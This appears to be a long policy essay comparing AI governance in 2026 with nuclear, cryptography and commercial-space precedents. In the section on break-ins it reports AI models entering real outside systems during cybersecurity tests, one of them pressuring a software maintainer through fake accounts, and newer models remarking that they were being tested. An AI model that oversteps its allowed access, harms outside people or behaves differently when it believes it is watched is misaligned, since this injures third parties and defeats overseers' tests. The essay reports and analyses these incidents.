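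The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, a dangerous model kept in a company's laboratory could fall largely outside the Act. Nuclear regulation has no such gap, because a reactor needs a licence before its operator sells any electricity.

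### Japan, South Korea and France

Japan and South Korea also passed general AI laws. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires the government to plan for AI and asks companies to cooperate, but does not fine them if they don't. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on the developers of very large models and, like the European law, exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

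| | UK | EU | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law covering frontier models | None | AI Act | AI Promotion Act | AI Basic Act |
| Training threshold | None | 10^25 operations | None | 10^26 operations |
| Approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

South Korea also started a programme for national AI models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and Naver, to develop them with publicly funded chips.

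France developed its nuclear bomb through a state organization, the CEA, but relied on Mistral, a private company in Paris, for AI models. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its services and the public bodies it oversees, including the CEA, access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

### Eighteen days without two models

Allied politicians reacted angrily when they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", as Just Security reported. Many allied governments had been using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Just Security pointed out that Trump's memorandum on military AI, signed a week earlier, was meant to protect the United States from losing access in this way.

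Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported other responses. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned of "digital colonization". French President Emmanuel Macron promoted AI cooperation with India. France cited the episode when it announced that it would replace the American company Palantir's software with a French alternative.

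The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called for European research at the frontier, supported by a share of Europe's public computing power. But the Council was suspicious of the growing number of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, and thought big technology companies had promoted fears of catastrophe to justify keeping the best models to themselves.

### What the allies paid for

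After June, Britain mostly spent money on buying from domestic companies and supporting research. Universities in Oxford and London received £60 million for AI laboratories later that month. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, described this as an approach for a country that could not match the spending of big technology companies. A procurement scheme opened in August (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026) and had grown to £180 million by December.

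The first two contracts were small. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the defence company Arondite received £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between suppliers' models, and Doubleword received £2 million to run leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for the government. Both companies keep their intellectual property, which DuPont could not do at Hanford. The contracts are a sensible response to the June ban, since a government that can switch models quickly, or already holds the weights of one, is much harder to cut off from AI.

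The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million to invest in startups, but the government had already promised that money in 2025. The fund offers each company up to a million hours of computing on AI chips, less than the roughly 2.8 million hours it took to train DeepSeek's V3, a model released in December 2024.

In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026) called this a major shift from the year before in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*. Yet on November 13, after a summit in Dublin, she said Europe needed €500 billion of investment, partly for its own leading models (Trend, *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026). The money was to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, which starts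 in 2028, but she had not yet presented her financing proposal.

The most concrete European plan is a joint laboratory for frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the European Future AI Lab will be a public-private venture and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, with just over €1 billion in initial funding. DeepSeek's 2026 funding round was worth more than ten times that amount.

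### Did exclusion work as it had in 1946?

Attlee's ministers took a little over five months to decide to build a bomb. The same interval, counted from June 12, 2026, ended just after the Dublin summit. By then the EU had an estimate but no budget for it, and Britain had already decided against a national project. Narayan told MPs in July that the government was not trying to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model, and preferred fields such as drug discovery and the design of chips for running models. A government could decide to build one in secret, as Attlee's decision did not become public until May 1948, but it probably could not gather the necessary chips unnoticed.

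The June episode probably made allies spend more on independence, but it did not create their programmes. South Korea had started its programme almost a year earlier, and the Commission had announced its package for chips and cloud computing in early June, before the ban. Only the European laboratory looks much like the nuclear programmes of the 1940s, though private companies will share in it.

One reason is that the ban was short and incomplete. A British physicist in 1947 did not know when American cooperation would resume and could not buy plutonium from anyone else. An allied company that lost Fable 5 could switch to GPT-5.5 or a Chinese open-weight model the same day. The other reason is that independence was harder to achieve. Britain could build its own reactors, but a European laboratory in 2026 would still have needed American chips, which the US government could also have restricted.

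Narayan proposed making Britain useful enough that others would not want to cut it off, which he called a "ladder of strategic leverage". Britain had tried this with uranium. It controlled part of the supply from the Belgian Congo, and in January 1948 it let the United States have more of the ore in return for limited technical information. The EU has better leverage today in ASML's lithography machines, but using it would risk retaliation that restricts the chips European laboratories need. So far, the allies have behaved more like Canada after 1946 than like Britain.

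### Why they chose different rules

Officials in London took the danger more seriously than many in Paris. Narayan told MPs that an existential catastrophe was unlikely but serious enough to plan for, while the French council doubted that frontier models were as dangerous as their makers claimed. This difference helps to explain why Britain built the stronger testing institute, but not why the EU passed the stricter law.

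Domestic industry and legal tradition explain more about British and EU policy. No frontier developer based in Britain was British-owned, since Google owns DeepMind, and the government feared that a demanding law would reduce its access to American models. It also preferred to let existing regulators deal with each use of AI. The EU had decades of experience in requiring foreign manufacturers to meet its standards before they could sell in its large market. France wanted to protect Mistral and pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models during negotiations over the AI Act.

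The EU's limited powers also shaped its law. Its treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Commission had to regulate AI mainly as a matter of trade within the single market. Governments can agree to give European bodies more power. In the Euratom treaty of 1957, six countries, including France, gave a new European body formal ownership of their civilian plutonium and enriched uranium and let its inspectors check the plants. No European government has proposed anything comparable for chips or model weights.

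### Markers 5, 7 and 8

None of these allies requires a licence before private activity can begin (marker 5). The EU comes closest because it imposes binding duties on developers, but they decide when to release a model, and the Commission can intervene only after release.

Denial even to allies (marker 7) remains a partial match. The British institute began testing the latest models in October, which the Cabinet Office said followed work with developers and the US government. This suggests that the institute's access now depends partly on the US government.

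Marker 8, a treaty with inspection, is a weak partial match for the EU and no match elsewhere. The Commission can demand access to a company's model on behalf of 27 countries, a form of international inspection, but it can't inspect military AI. In 2024 Belfield suggested that the network of national safety institutes could grow into an international agency whose inspectors would certify countries before they could import advanced chips. By December 2026 the institutes were testing models and exchanging methods, the first steps in his plan, but had no authority to inspect anyone. The British committee has asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention and hopes to see one in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

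## Whether strict control needs a demonstration event

A common explanation for the weak match between AI policy and nuclear policy is that AI has had no Hiroshima. The argument is that governments accept strict controls only after a demonstration event, a single public event that shows a technology's power beyond dispute. In her July 2026 essay *Britain's place in the new world order*, Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, wrote that countries reached agreements on nuclear weapons only after seeing their power, and that "we cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima", according to Bernama's *UK's Cooper*. But if agreements come only after such an event, her appeal to act early was likely to fail.

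Some people in the industry seem to expect that governments will not impose strict control on AI until an event demonstrates the danger. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls the head of an AI company, whom he does not name, telling him that governments would not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered this the best case.

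### Shocks and persuasion

The thesis draws on a theory of how problems get a government's attention. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. Problems often need a push, and he called a crisis that provides it a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland's focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 fits the theory well, because it ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get just as much attention but seldom change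 American policy.

Securitization theory does not require a demonstration event. Baele and Thomson cite Ole Wæver's early view that an issue becomes a security problem when elites declare it one. In the fuller theory, the audience's agreement also matters, and it depends partly on the speaker's legitimacy and the circumstances. A disaster would presumably make agreement more likely, but a trusted expert with a frightening calculation might be enough.

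If strict controls require a focusing event, they should never come before a public shock. If persuasion can be enough, some controls should follow a warning alone, and some shocks should produce no controls because nobody convinced the audience of their significance. A control that follows a shock fits both theories, so the most informative cases are controls adopted without one.

### What triggered each nuclear step

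The Manhattan Project grew out of a calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, who estimated in March 1940 that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a bomb was practicable and could be ready by the end of 1943. It estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was not ready until the summer of 1945. It needed about 140 pounds of enriched uranium and was roughly eight times as powerful as the committee had predicted.

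Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to President Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. Roosevelt approved a much faster research effort and, three months later, production. Nobody achieved a nuclear chain reaction until December 1942, after both decisions. The attack on Pearl Harbor came between them and must have made the second easier, but it provided no evidence about atomic energy.

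Persuasion did not always work. Einstein's 1939 warning led to a committee that spent $6,000 on its first experiments. In early 1942 the German army judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research to civilians. Stalin approved a modest programme during the war, partly because of his spies' reports, and made it a national priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

| Nuclear step | What came shortly before | Who had to agree |
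|---|---|---|
| US decision to build the bomb, 1941–42 | The MAUD report | Roosevelt and a few advisers |
| Soviet crash programme, August 1945 | Hiroshima | Stalin |
| Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | Hiroshima | Congress |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Pressure from industry and competition from abroad | Congress |
| US–British defence agreement, 1958 | Sputnik and a British hydrogen bomb test | Both governments and Congress |
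| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The Cuban missile crisis and protests over fallout | Three governments and the US Senate |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | India's test of May 1974 | Seven governments |
| Treaties on nuclear accidents, September 1986 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA member states |

A visible event seems to have mattered more when more people had to agree. Roosevelt could start a secret programme based on a committee's estimates, but legislatures and groups of governments mostly tightened controls after an event they could all see. Such an event may therefore be necessary for public law but not for a secret programme.

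The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is weaker evidence than it seems that strict control needs a demonstration event. Congress could not have passed a law on atomic energy in 1944, because almost none of its members knew that the Manhattan Project existed. War Department lawyers had drafted a control bill by July 1945, before Hiroshima. The bombing both frightened people and ended the secrecy, so the Act can't show whether ending the secrecy alone would have been enough to bring about strict control. AI was never secret in this way, so lawmakers could learn about it without a demonstration event.

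Chernobyl is also a less promising precedent than Russell's executive thought. Fallout crossed many borders, and the IAEA already had the staff and standing to draft treaties, so its members adopted two within five months. But one treaty requires countries to report accidents, and the other makes it easier for them to help one another. Neither gives an international body the power to license or close a reactor.

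### Sputnik comparisons

People who compared AI events with a historical shock often chose Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee described the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol as China's Sputnik moment. In January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 a Sputnik moment too.

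The choice matters because Sputnik showed a rival's technical ability, whereas Hiroshima showed the harm the technology could do to anyone. Washington responded to Sputnik by funding research and science teaching. Three weeks after the launch, President Eisenhower promised Britain that he would ask Congress to loosen the Atomic Energy Act so that the two countries could share nuclear secrets again. A Sputnik moment for AI would therefore suggest that governments should help their own laboratories and move faster. President Trump drew that conclusion from R1, calling it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

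### State action around five AI events

The table lists the main government measures taken in the six months before and after each of five AI events. The six months after the last event had not ended by early December 2026.

| Event | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | No major controls | South Korea promises 1 trillion won for AI; China adopts a three-year industry plan |
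| ChatGPT, November 2022 | US chip export controls | Dutch and Japanese understanding on chip equipment; Italy blocks ChatGPT for four weeks; China drafts rules on generative AI |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Biden's security memorandum; wider chip controls; the diffusion framework | Trump revokes the reporting order and abandons the framework; he restricts Nvidia's H20, then relents |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Trump allows H200 sales to China; the Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Voluntary testing order; 18-day export ban; Illinois audit law; US–China incident channel; federal task force |
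| Break-ins during tests, disclosed July–September 2026 | The testing order; the export ban and its withdrawal | EU questions to companies; British plan for incident reports; US–China incident channel; federal task force; US drops its control on model weights |

The chip rules of October 2022 are the clearest problem for the thesis that strict control needs a demonstration event. They were among the strictest AI measures of the period, and they came eight weeks before ChatGPT drew public attention to AI. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had made the case in a September speech that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. No AI disaster had occurred, and the government acted on an argument about what China might do with the chips.

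American policy loosened after R1, even though the model embarrassed American companies and raised doubts about the export controls. R1 did not cause all of this loosening. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's reporting order, and he did so on the day DeepSeek released the model, a week before the stock market reacted.

Mythos Preview is the best case for the thesis that strict control needs a demonstration event. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes how the administration went from Vice President Vance mocking safety "hand-wringing" in February 2025 to planning government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that spring to give officials early access. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) reports that someone in national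 security said, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." This isn't literally true, since in 2024 Biden had ordered the NSA to test models, but far more officials cared after Mythos.

Even so, Mythos was not much like Hiroshima, because most people could not try the model and officials were responding to expert evidence about a possible danger, as Roosevelt had in 1941. But Anthropic had announced the danger publicly, so the episode partly fits both theories and is hard to use as evidence for one over the other.

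### When models broke into real systems

The break-ins of 2026 came closer to a real accident. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic disclosed four other cases between July 30 and September 9. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their environment was real, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's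 *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, and it says no harm resulted. In the institute's replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

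These incidents meet several of Birkland's conditions, since they were sudden and new and showed that worse could happen. But companies announced them one at a time, often weeks later, and the known damage was small. By early December the main official responses were questions, proposals and a task force. In November the United States dropped its control on model weights, which it had never enforced. That decision probably had little to do with the break-ins, but a government badly frightened by them would have been unlikely to make it.

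### Problems with the test

Choosing the events afterwards can make either theory look good. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance which ones will matter, and it is tempting to remember only those that did. The table, for example, omits Anthropic's November 2025 report that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the model doing most of the work. Less than four weeks later, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China.

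The six-month window is arbitrary as well. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act five days short of a year after Hiroshima, and the nuclear suppliers did not meet until the year after India's test, so both classic nuclear cases would fall outside it. With a one-year window, Biden's reporting order would count as a response to ChatGPT, released 11 months earlier, and a law passed by April 2027 could still count as a response to Mythos. A longer window would also include more events that could have caused the response instead.

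Other events could also explain the policy changes. R1 coincided with a change of president, and Mythos with the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Platformer also mentions a public backlash against data centres that was putting the administration at odds with its own supporters. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complained that weeks after the June restrictions there was still no official notice of what had triggered them or why they had ended. The September summit and the October task force fall within six months of both Mythos and the first break-ins, so the table cannot show which one prompted them. With only five events, judging one cause differently could change the result.

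A more basic objection is that AI may never produce a single clear event. Yashwant Singh argues in a Times of Israel blog post that there will be no Hiroshima moment because the worst harms, such as people losing the habit of reasoning for themselves, are slow. Those harms may be slow, but a cyberattack on a power grid would be sudden enough. Dispute over the cause seems a bigger obstacle. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody can analyse in detail what goes wrong inside an AI. People could already blame the break-ins on either the models' behaviour or the engineers who had left the models connected to the internet.

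Gradual problems can change policy. *Bridging the Gap* noted in 2021, well before ChatGPT, that incidents of algorithmic discrimination and surveillance had led to new rules. DeLeo and colleagues report research finding that single events seldom make reform possible, but repeated experience with a problem does. They also studied Covid, which Aschenbrenner used as his model for a sudden government takeover of AI. Congress passed a great deal of relief and emergency spending in 2020 but had not yet reformed the institutions meant to prevent another pandemic. A frightening year for AI could similarly lead to large budgets but little lasting control.

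### Rivals first, domestic companies later

Strict control does not always need a demonstration event, since both the Manhattan Project and the 2022 chip controls came from expert argument without a public demonstration. A narrower claim fits the American record better. Washington restricted a foreign rival on the basis of a warning, but it put binding duties on its own frontier developers only after an event the public had noticed. The reporting order followed ChatGPT, and the June directive followed Mythos by 66 days. This makes political sense, since American companies have lobbyists and customers, while Chinese chip buyers have no representation in Congress. However, the pattern rests on only two cases and does not hold everywhere. China regulated its companies' recommendation algorithms in 2021, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act that April, although negotiators added most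 of the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT.

Governments evidently don't need a catastrophe to impose moderate controls, since neither ChatGPT nor Mythos was one. We don't know whether they need one to adopt state ownership, automatic secrecy or a licence to train models, because no AI event has come close to Hiroshima and no government has adopted those measures.

On November 30, 2026, Britain began a new attempt to persuade other governments to keep AI under human control. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the transcript published by Byrne (2026), quotes the letter's warning that companies are using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this is speeding up development. As with the MAUD report, government experts were warning a head of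 government about something that had not yet happened. Burnham's response was much milder than Roosevelt's. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He planned to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, where he would have to persuade governments that had seen no disaster.

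## Cryptography and commercial space as closer precedents

The US government has also controlled strategic technologies, such as cryptography and commercial spaceflight, without waiting for a disaster or taking over the companies that make them. Both fields began as near-monopolies of the state and passed largely into private hands, whereas companies led frontier AI from the start.

### Codes as munitions

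Until the 1970s the NSA had almost no American competition in advanced cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets strangers exchange secret messages. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes an internal NSA history according to which the agency "regarded the technique as classified", although the two men had used no secret material. Cryptography had no equivalent of the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons, under which the NSA's view might have been enough to stop them.

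The law listed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society that published Hellman's work that its papers and conferences might break the arms-export rules. Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally present the work, but warned that the university could not serve a jail sentence for him if he was convicted. Hellman presented it that October, and the government did nothing. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

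The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a law on cryptographic research modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to remove Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration cared about academic freedom. The government also put secrecy orders on two private patent applications, for an encryption device and a cheap voice scrambler, but withdrew both orders in 1978 after protests.

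Inman settled for voluntary review, which began in 1980. Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) describes a system in which authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. If they disliked the agency's response, they could appeal to a panel of five, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA. They could also ignore the result. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, found a security problem in two, and resolved both cases with the authors. George Davida, the professor who had invented the encryption device, feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory, but it never did. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses of cryptography multiplied, though the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in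 effect.

### PGP, Clipper and the rules of 2000

Export licensing lasted longer. In the mid-1990s the State Department refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that could try every 56-bit key in about nine days, or every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

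The export limit also weakened encryption inside the United States. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* (Jarvis and Martin) explains that manufacturers often made only the weaker version because it was legal in both markets. But no law prohibited distributing strong encryption within the country. Phil Zimmermann released the free encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported it, then dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

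In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators with a court order, an arrangement called key escrow. The administration adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although virtually all the written comments opposed it. Later it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop products with recoverable keys.

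In November 1996 President Clinton moved most non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. *Executive Order 13026* let officials consider whether foreign companies sold similar products, but did not require them to relax a control for that reason. Officials relaxed the controls in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to private customers nearly everywhere, usually after a technical review. An exporter could ship to these customers 30 days after filing a complete request unless the bureau objected. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they emailed the bureau the code's location.

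The courts had meanwhile considered whether code was speech. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued because he needed a licence to publish it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, and Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that they gave officials "boundless discretion". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, then sent the case back to the lower court after the government loosened the rules.

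### Why the controls gave way

The Clinton administration pursued key escrow for three years after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in Clipper in 1994. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls the flaw Clipper's "final death blow", which may be true of the chip itself. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who took part in the dispute and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign customers mattered most. PGP was too hard for most people to use. The co-chair of Clinton's encryption committee recalled that briefings for senior officials never treated the court cases as important to the policy.

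Eleven people's memories after more than 20 years are weak evidence, and one of them, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the court rulings were the main cause. But the commercial explanation fits the timing. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. American companies could then argue that foreigners would buy encryption elsewhere. Kehl and colleagues report that by 1999 more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption. Lengthening a key also took a programmer little effort, so foreign competitors could easily exceed any limit on key length.

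The controls had some effect before they collapsed. Inman said that strong encryption had spread abroad more slowly than he feared, though he attributed this to a lack of demand. The NSA also used less public methods. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key in a national encryption standard, and they compromised on 56 bits. The government still wanted to read encrypted messages after it gave up most licensing. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a later programme to insert weaknesses into commercial products.

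### Licences for rockets and cameras

When a Texas company launched the first privately funded American rocket into space in 1982, the State Department treated the launch as an export because the rocket was leaving the country. Congress replaced this makeshift arrangement with the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984, which made the Transportation Department responsible for licensing private launches. Officials review a launch for its effects on public safety, national security and foreign policy. In 1988 Congress also offered to cover up to $1.5 billion in damage claims beyond a company's insurance, much as it had protected the nuclear industry in 1957.

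The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 opened the way for private imaging satellites licensed by the Commerce Department. The licences let the government order a company to stop taking or selling pictures of a place, a power known as shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of the area for about $1.9 million a month, which presumably spared it a lawsuit from news organizations. In 2020 the Commerce Department decided to impose few conditions on satellites whose images customers could already get from foreign companies.

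Clinton moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce list in 1996, as he did with encryption, but Congress returned them to the munitions list in March 1999. Members of Congress had accused two American manufacturers of helping China improve its rockets. A European manufacturer began to advertise satellites free of controlled American parts, and American companies complained of lost sales. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce list but kept the ban on sending them to China.

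Meanwhile the US government came to depend on Elon Musk's SpaceX. By 2024 the company was making about half the world's orbital launches, and its Dragon capsule was the only spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts from American soil. SpaceX also had its own policies, and in 2022 Musk refused a request to extend its Starlink internet service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

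### The eight markers

| Marker | Cryptography, 1976–2000 | Commercial space since 1984 | Frontier AI in the US by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State ownership | None | Partial: the state owns major launch sites, companies own rockets and satellites | None |
| 2. Automatic secrecy | Partial: secrecy orders on some patents | Partial: limits on sharing rocket designs with foreigners | Weak partial |
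| 3. State-run programme | Partial: the NSA designed its own codes | Partial: NASA has its own rocket | Weak partial |
| 4. Firms only as contractors | None | Partial: licences let the state interrupt imaging | Partial |
| 5. Licence before activity | Partial: for exports and for posting code online | Full for launches and imaging | Partial |
| 6. Supplier controls abroad | Partial: loose coordination with allies | Nearly full for large rockets, partial for satellites | Partial |
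| 7. Denial to allies | Partial: allies mostly got weaker products | Partial: allies needed licences for satellites | Partial |
| 8. Treaty with inspection | None | Partial: the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, with hardly any inspection | None |

By these scores, AI is closer to cryptography than to space, and much closer to either than to atomic energy in 1947, which fully matched six markers. But "partial" can describe very different measures, so it matters which ones match.

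### Where AI policy repeats them

The voluntary testing of AI models that began in 2026 resembles the NSA's review of cryptography papers. In both, the NSA judges private work before its release, and the developer or researcher may decline. The older system also had an appeal panel with an outside majority. Wallerstein doubted that the cryptography system would work in other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. Frontier developers are also few, so a similar system could probably handle their models but not all AI research.

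The June directive against Anthropic's models repeated the broad definition of "export" that officials had used against PGP. As with PGP, a rule about foreigners also took a product away from Americans. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere, as opponents of the encryption rules had also argued. In October, however, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

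Licensing AI by capability has precedents in both fields. Officials have used key length for encryption, image sharpness for satellites, and chip performance and the number of training operations for AI. Such limits tend to rise. The encryption limit went from 40 bits to 56 and then 64 before officials removed it for most buyers, and the limits on chips for China have also loosened.

SpaceX is the best precedent for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, since both companies set limits on military use of their products. The outcomes differed because the government could replace Claude with other companies' models but had no substitute for SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft. A supplier's freedom to set terms therefore seems to depend more on whether the government can buy from a competitor than on the law.

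### Where the precedents fail

Anyone with a home computer could run PGP, and a good programmer could write something like it. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of scarce chips, which means far fewer people can evade a control on training. The difference shrinks once a developer publishes the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export rules can then help only if they target the right chokepoints. Cryptography is therefore a good precedent for controls on published models, but not for controls on training.

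AI developers may also get less help from the courts than cryptographers did. Bernstein's lawyers could argue that programmers read and write source code, whereas model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. An article in Lawfare rejects the idea that the Bernstein case establishes a general right to distribute weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but still wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

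Cryptography is also mainly defensive. Strong encryption hinders spies and the police, but it protects banks, hospitals and companies. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. An AI model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so wide access does not obviously make a country safer.

Neither cryptography nor commercial space was widely thought to threaten human survival. Rockets come closest, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead. Seven governments agreed on common export rules for missiles and large rockets in 1987 for that reason. If officials came to believe the warnings about extinction from AI, they would have a reason for strict control that they never had with encryption or private satellites.

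### Chips and plutonium

The nuclear comparison is strongest for chips. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb. They produced a credible design in about three years, which suggested that the main obstacle for a new nuclear power was getting plutonium or enriched uranium. Similarly, students everywhere can learn how language models work, but only a few companies can make the chips that train the best ones. Encryption had no such bottleneck, because someone who knew the mathematics had everything needed to make the product.

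This is a good argument that chip controls can last longer than encryption controls did. It doesn't show that nuclear policy is the best comparison, because satellites are also complex hardware made by a few manufacturers. The United States sold satellites to China, then banned the sales after a scandal, and foreign manufacturers used the ban to win customers. Its chip policy has changed direction in a similar way. Although chips are closer to nuclear technology in how controllable they are, Washington has controlled them more like satellites.

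### What each would predict

If AI follows cryptography, the government will keep voluntary testing but stop trying to license models once foreign models are as good. It will settle for notice and a short review, and pursue its other aims through standards, research funding and secret arrangements with companies. The removal of model weights from the export-control list in November 2026 is consistent with this pattern. Even a major attack might not reverse the trend. Blaze notes that the Bush administration made no serious attempt to restrict encryption after September 11, 2001, and loosened the remaining export rules in 2004.

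If AI followed the space precedent, Congress would pass more laws. It would put a civilian agency in charge of licensing the strongest models, share the liability for accidents, and let officials suspend a service in an emergency. Export policy would stay unstable. In December 2026 the Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, but described a middle path as more likely. The history of satellites suggests that one scandal could end such a compromise within a year or two.

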